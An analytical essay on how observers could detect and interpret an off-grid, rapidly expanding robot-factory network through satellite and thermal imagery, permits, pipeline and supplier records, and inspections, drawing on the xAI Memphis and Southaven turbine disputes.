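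Pollution measurements were less informative than the photographs. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide over South Memphis had risen by only 3%, although peak levels right around the site had risen by 79%. Such a comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the turbines from that of traffic, weather and other industry. Scientific American reports that readings from ground monitors around one nearby house exceeded the federal daily standard for fine particles about a third of the time, but that the readings could not show how much came from the plant.

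The Memphis turbines could emit more than 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. A 100 MW plant that stayed under 250 tons would emit at most an eighth of that, so pollution satellites are a poor way to find one. They could detect xAI's newer plant in Southaven, Mississippi, much more easily. Its turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*.

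Thermal cameras can also work from orbit. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that these images often show a data centre starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. This is plausible, but it is a sales claim. According to DataCentreNews UK, the company also hopes to monitor steel and cement works, and says a future fleet could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. Blast furnaces and kilns are far hotter than a machine shop, so thermal images would be most useful for detecting a closed network that made its own steel.

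xAI was an easy target. It had a famous owner and a site next to a large city, and it publicised its computers. The case shows how well outsiders can measure a plant they already know about, but it says little about how quickly they would find one in a remote desert.

### Finding a site that nobody has announced

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers mostly learn of the large AI data centres in its public database from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup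 generators and an electrical substation.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%. It may miss many sites below 100 MW. The 99 sites it covered in July had a combined computing load of 15.7 GW, according to Epoch AI, or about 160 MW each on average. A 100 MW factory network would be smaller than the average site. Until the database opened in late 2025, the capacity and progress of such sites were unclear, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), although some of them cost tens of billions of dollars.

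Satellite images are excellent for monitoring construction once observers know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists used them to follow a planned 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show construction yards there, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one picture of a 15-square-kilometre solar field would cost from about $200 to several thousand dollars. According to the federation's report, however, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

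Epoch estimates a site's power use by counting and measuring its cooling fans. It expects 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch first estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Researchers studying how to verify international AI agreements have asked whether a government could find undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for finding the construction of data centres, chip fabs and power plants, but doubtful for telling a data centre from other industrial buildings. Infrared images might help because a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. A factory that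 never stopped would too, so steady warmth would show only that a site was busy.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three parts: controlling known sites, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the sites get smaller. They think nobody could rule out an undeclared data centre of roughly 10 to 100 MW if its owner were trying to hide it, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10 MW threshold rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

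Detection also depends on who is looking. A foreign government can buy satellite images without anyone's permission, but it needs access to the airspace to fly a plane or drone over a site. Public permits are common in the US but a much less reliable source elsewhere. If a country shielded the network, outsiders could not rely on neighbours, journalists and environmental lawyers, who did most of the detecting at Memphis.

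### Records that an off-grid site still leaves

Being off-grid removes the utility's records from view but leaves most of the others:

| Record | Does an off-grid site create it? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a utility for power, and meter data | No | Size and timing of the load |
| Federal yearly survey of power plants (US) | No, if it has no link to the grid | Type and size of each generator |
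| Air permit | Yes, if it burns gas or has large backup diesels | Number and size of engines, often a site plan |
| Pipeline contract and route approval | Yes, if its gas arrives by interstate pipeline | Gas use per day |
| Land purchases and building permits | Usually | Area, buildings, nominal owner |
| Orders for turbines, panels and batteries | Yes, unless it makes its own | Capacity, buyer and delivery date |

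Utility records can reveal a lot about a site's size. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image marked with the capacity of two substations serving xAI, and in May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had asked for 150 MW more. Observers of an off-grid site would have to estimate such figures from its turbines or panels.

Losing meter data would matter less for working out a site's purpose, because the data reveal little about it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a constant load of 10 MW could belong to a data centre, a paper mill, a chip fab or a hospital campus. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW.

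Air permits can partly replace the missing utility data. Epoch AI finds that applications for gas turbines often include blueprints, the planned number of buildings, the address and the owner. Generating power off-grid does not remove the need for air permits. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI*, sent on behalf of the NAACP, describes the first 27 Southaven turbines as "functionally, an unpermitted power plant" with emissions far above the federal threshold. But applications can come late, as when xAI applied for its Memphis permit seven months after the first turbines. A site that ran on solar power with small generators might not need a major air permit.

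Gas purchases also leave public records. Interstate pipeline companies in the US publish their customers' names and contracted volumes. At Project Jupiter, the review of the pipeline's route made the planned gas flow public, and anyone could work out from it that the site was meant to generate more than 2 GW.

Equipment makers see orders before anything is visible on the ground. A handful of them supply most off-grid data centres, so few people would know about a large order. Governments could also follow imported components through customs records, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes for the equipment in large data centres.

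How much an order stands out depends on its share of the market. The panels for a 100 MW network would be only 0.15% of what the world installs each year, but a 10 GW network would need about 15%, which the industry would notice. The computers are harder to notice. At one server for every 32 robots, the 69,000 robots in the 100 MW example need about 17,000 AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders cannot account for roughly a million of the 20.2 million such chips made so far. Epoch had traced about 78% of the chips to an owner but only 15% to a particular site.

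Commercial secrecy delays this kind of research but does not stop it. No public queue lists planned data centres, and developers work through holding companies such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, yet Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding more than 500 planned sites. A closed network would place fewer outside orders, but it would need its own mines, smelters and steelworks, which are much larger than the factory they supply and easier to see.

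### What is the factory making?

Physics supports the view that energy use would make a large buildup impossible to hide. A network needs more power as it makes more robots, and above about 1 GW it needs either a solar field the size of a city or a major gas supply. Several kinds of evidence are also largely independent. If satellites had a 70% chance of finding a site and purchase records had an independent 50% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them would find it.

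Others expect the network to grow openly as ordinary industry, and they are right that detecting it would resolve little. More than a hundred off-grid gas plants for data centres are already planned in the US, so one more would attract local complaints about noise and smoke, not a security inquiry. Doubling every year would not look strange either, since the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Robot makers usually want publicity for a new factory, as UBTECH did at Liuzhou.

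Outsiders often cannot tell who is using a site, even when they know about it. Epoch AI says this can be true even of a data centre it has analysed perfectly, because the contracts are secret. A factory's purpose is harder still to determine, since machine tools that make robot joints can also make weapon parts, and a robot that carries boxes can carry other things.

Counting lorries would help little, because a year's output of 100,000 robots would fill only 300 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each, less than one a day. It matters more where the robots go, since sales leave invoices, tax records and repair contracts. If most of the robots stay and put up the next building, the factory is copying itself, and repeated satellite images could show new halls, solar fields and battery yards appearing beside it even though it sells little.

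Staffing is another clue, and the Federation of American Scientists treats parked vehicles as evidence that staff are on site. A hall of 100,000 square metres that stays warm all night beside a nearly empty car park is probably highly automated. That alone isn't suspicious, since automated warehouses might look similar.

Suppliers could reveal more about the buildup than its energy use would. A plant making 100,000 humanoid robots a year would need about a fifth of the world's current output of precision gears. The gear makers would know the buyer was building robots on a huge scale, and they could ask who was buying the finished robots. Orders for explosives, military sensors or weapon components would be much stronger evidence of a coercive purpose, and many governments already license those purchases.

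An inspection would come closest to settling the matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses inspections of suspected data centres, suppliers' records, tamper-evident cameras, and checks of buildings against their declared designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do. Inspectors could check a robot factory the same way, and also examine its production lines and where the finished robots went. But no international agreement requires anyone to declare a robot factory. An inspection would also show only what the factory currently makes, and a software update could give the same robots a different job.

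Employees might know the purpose of the buildup before any outsider did, so most proposals for AI agreements include protection for whistleblowers. But the automation that makes a small group dangerous can also replace most of the network's workers, leaving fewer people who could come forward.

### How much time would a warning give?

The value of a warning depends on how much the network grows before anyone acts. The table compares a closed network that puts half its energy into expansion, a network that doubles yearly, and Binder's light solar design with construction delays.

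| Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in 60 days | Growth in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 years | 9.6 years | 4% | 22% |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 12% | 78% |
| 16 days | 53 days | 13-fold | Shortages of materials would stop it first |

US law requires 60 days' notice before a citizen can sue over an air-pollution violation, and outsiders took ten months to count the turbines at Memphis. Both delays are tolerable if the network doubles yearly, because observers who first noticed it at 100 MW would have more than six years before it reached 10 GW.

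Better sensors also add more warning time when growth is slow. Finding the network at 10 MW instead of 100 MW adds 3.3 years of warning if it doubles yearly but only 53 days if it doubles every 16 days.

Construction gives some warning too. The large data centres that Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Land clearing is visible in free images throughout that period. A network that doubled yearly would give less notice, since its sites would have to be built in months.

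Observers may also have plenty of warning and still achieve little. By April 2026, a year after the thermal images of Memphis, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had taken no action against xAI, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. The NAACP sued over Southaven that month, when it knew of 27 unpermitted turbines. By July there were 59, according to International Business Times. At the end of October, the judge refused to dismiss the case. A network that doubled every year would have grown by almost half between the filing and that ruling.

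A government would presumably move faster against a suspected private army than against a source of smog, but at 100 MW the evidence of an army would be ambiguous. Acting early would mean confronting a company that might only be building robots for warehouses, while waiting for proof would let the network grow.

A doubling time of weeks would resolve some of that ambiguity, because no ordinary business grows so fast. A 100 MW site powered by Binder's film would spread from 3.4 to 34 square kilometres in 53 days. Sentinel-2 passes over the same place about every five days, so analysts would get roughly three images per doubling in clear weather. They would know within a month or two that something unprecedented was happening, but would have only weeks to persuade a government and decide what to do.

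In that case the more useful warning would come before the growth started, while somebody was still developing the film and testing it outdoors. That work would use very little energy, so observers who watched only for power plants, heat and gas would miss it.
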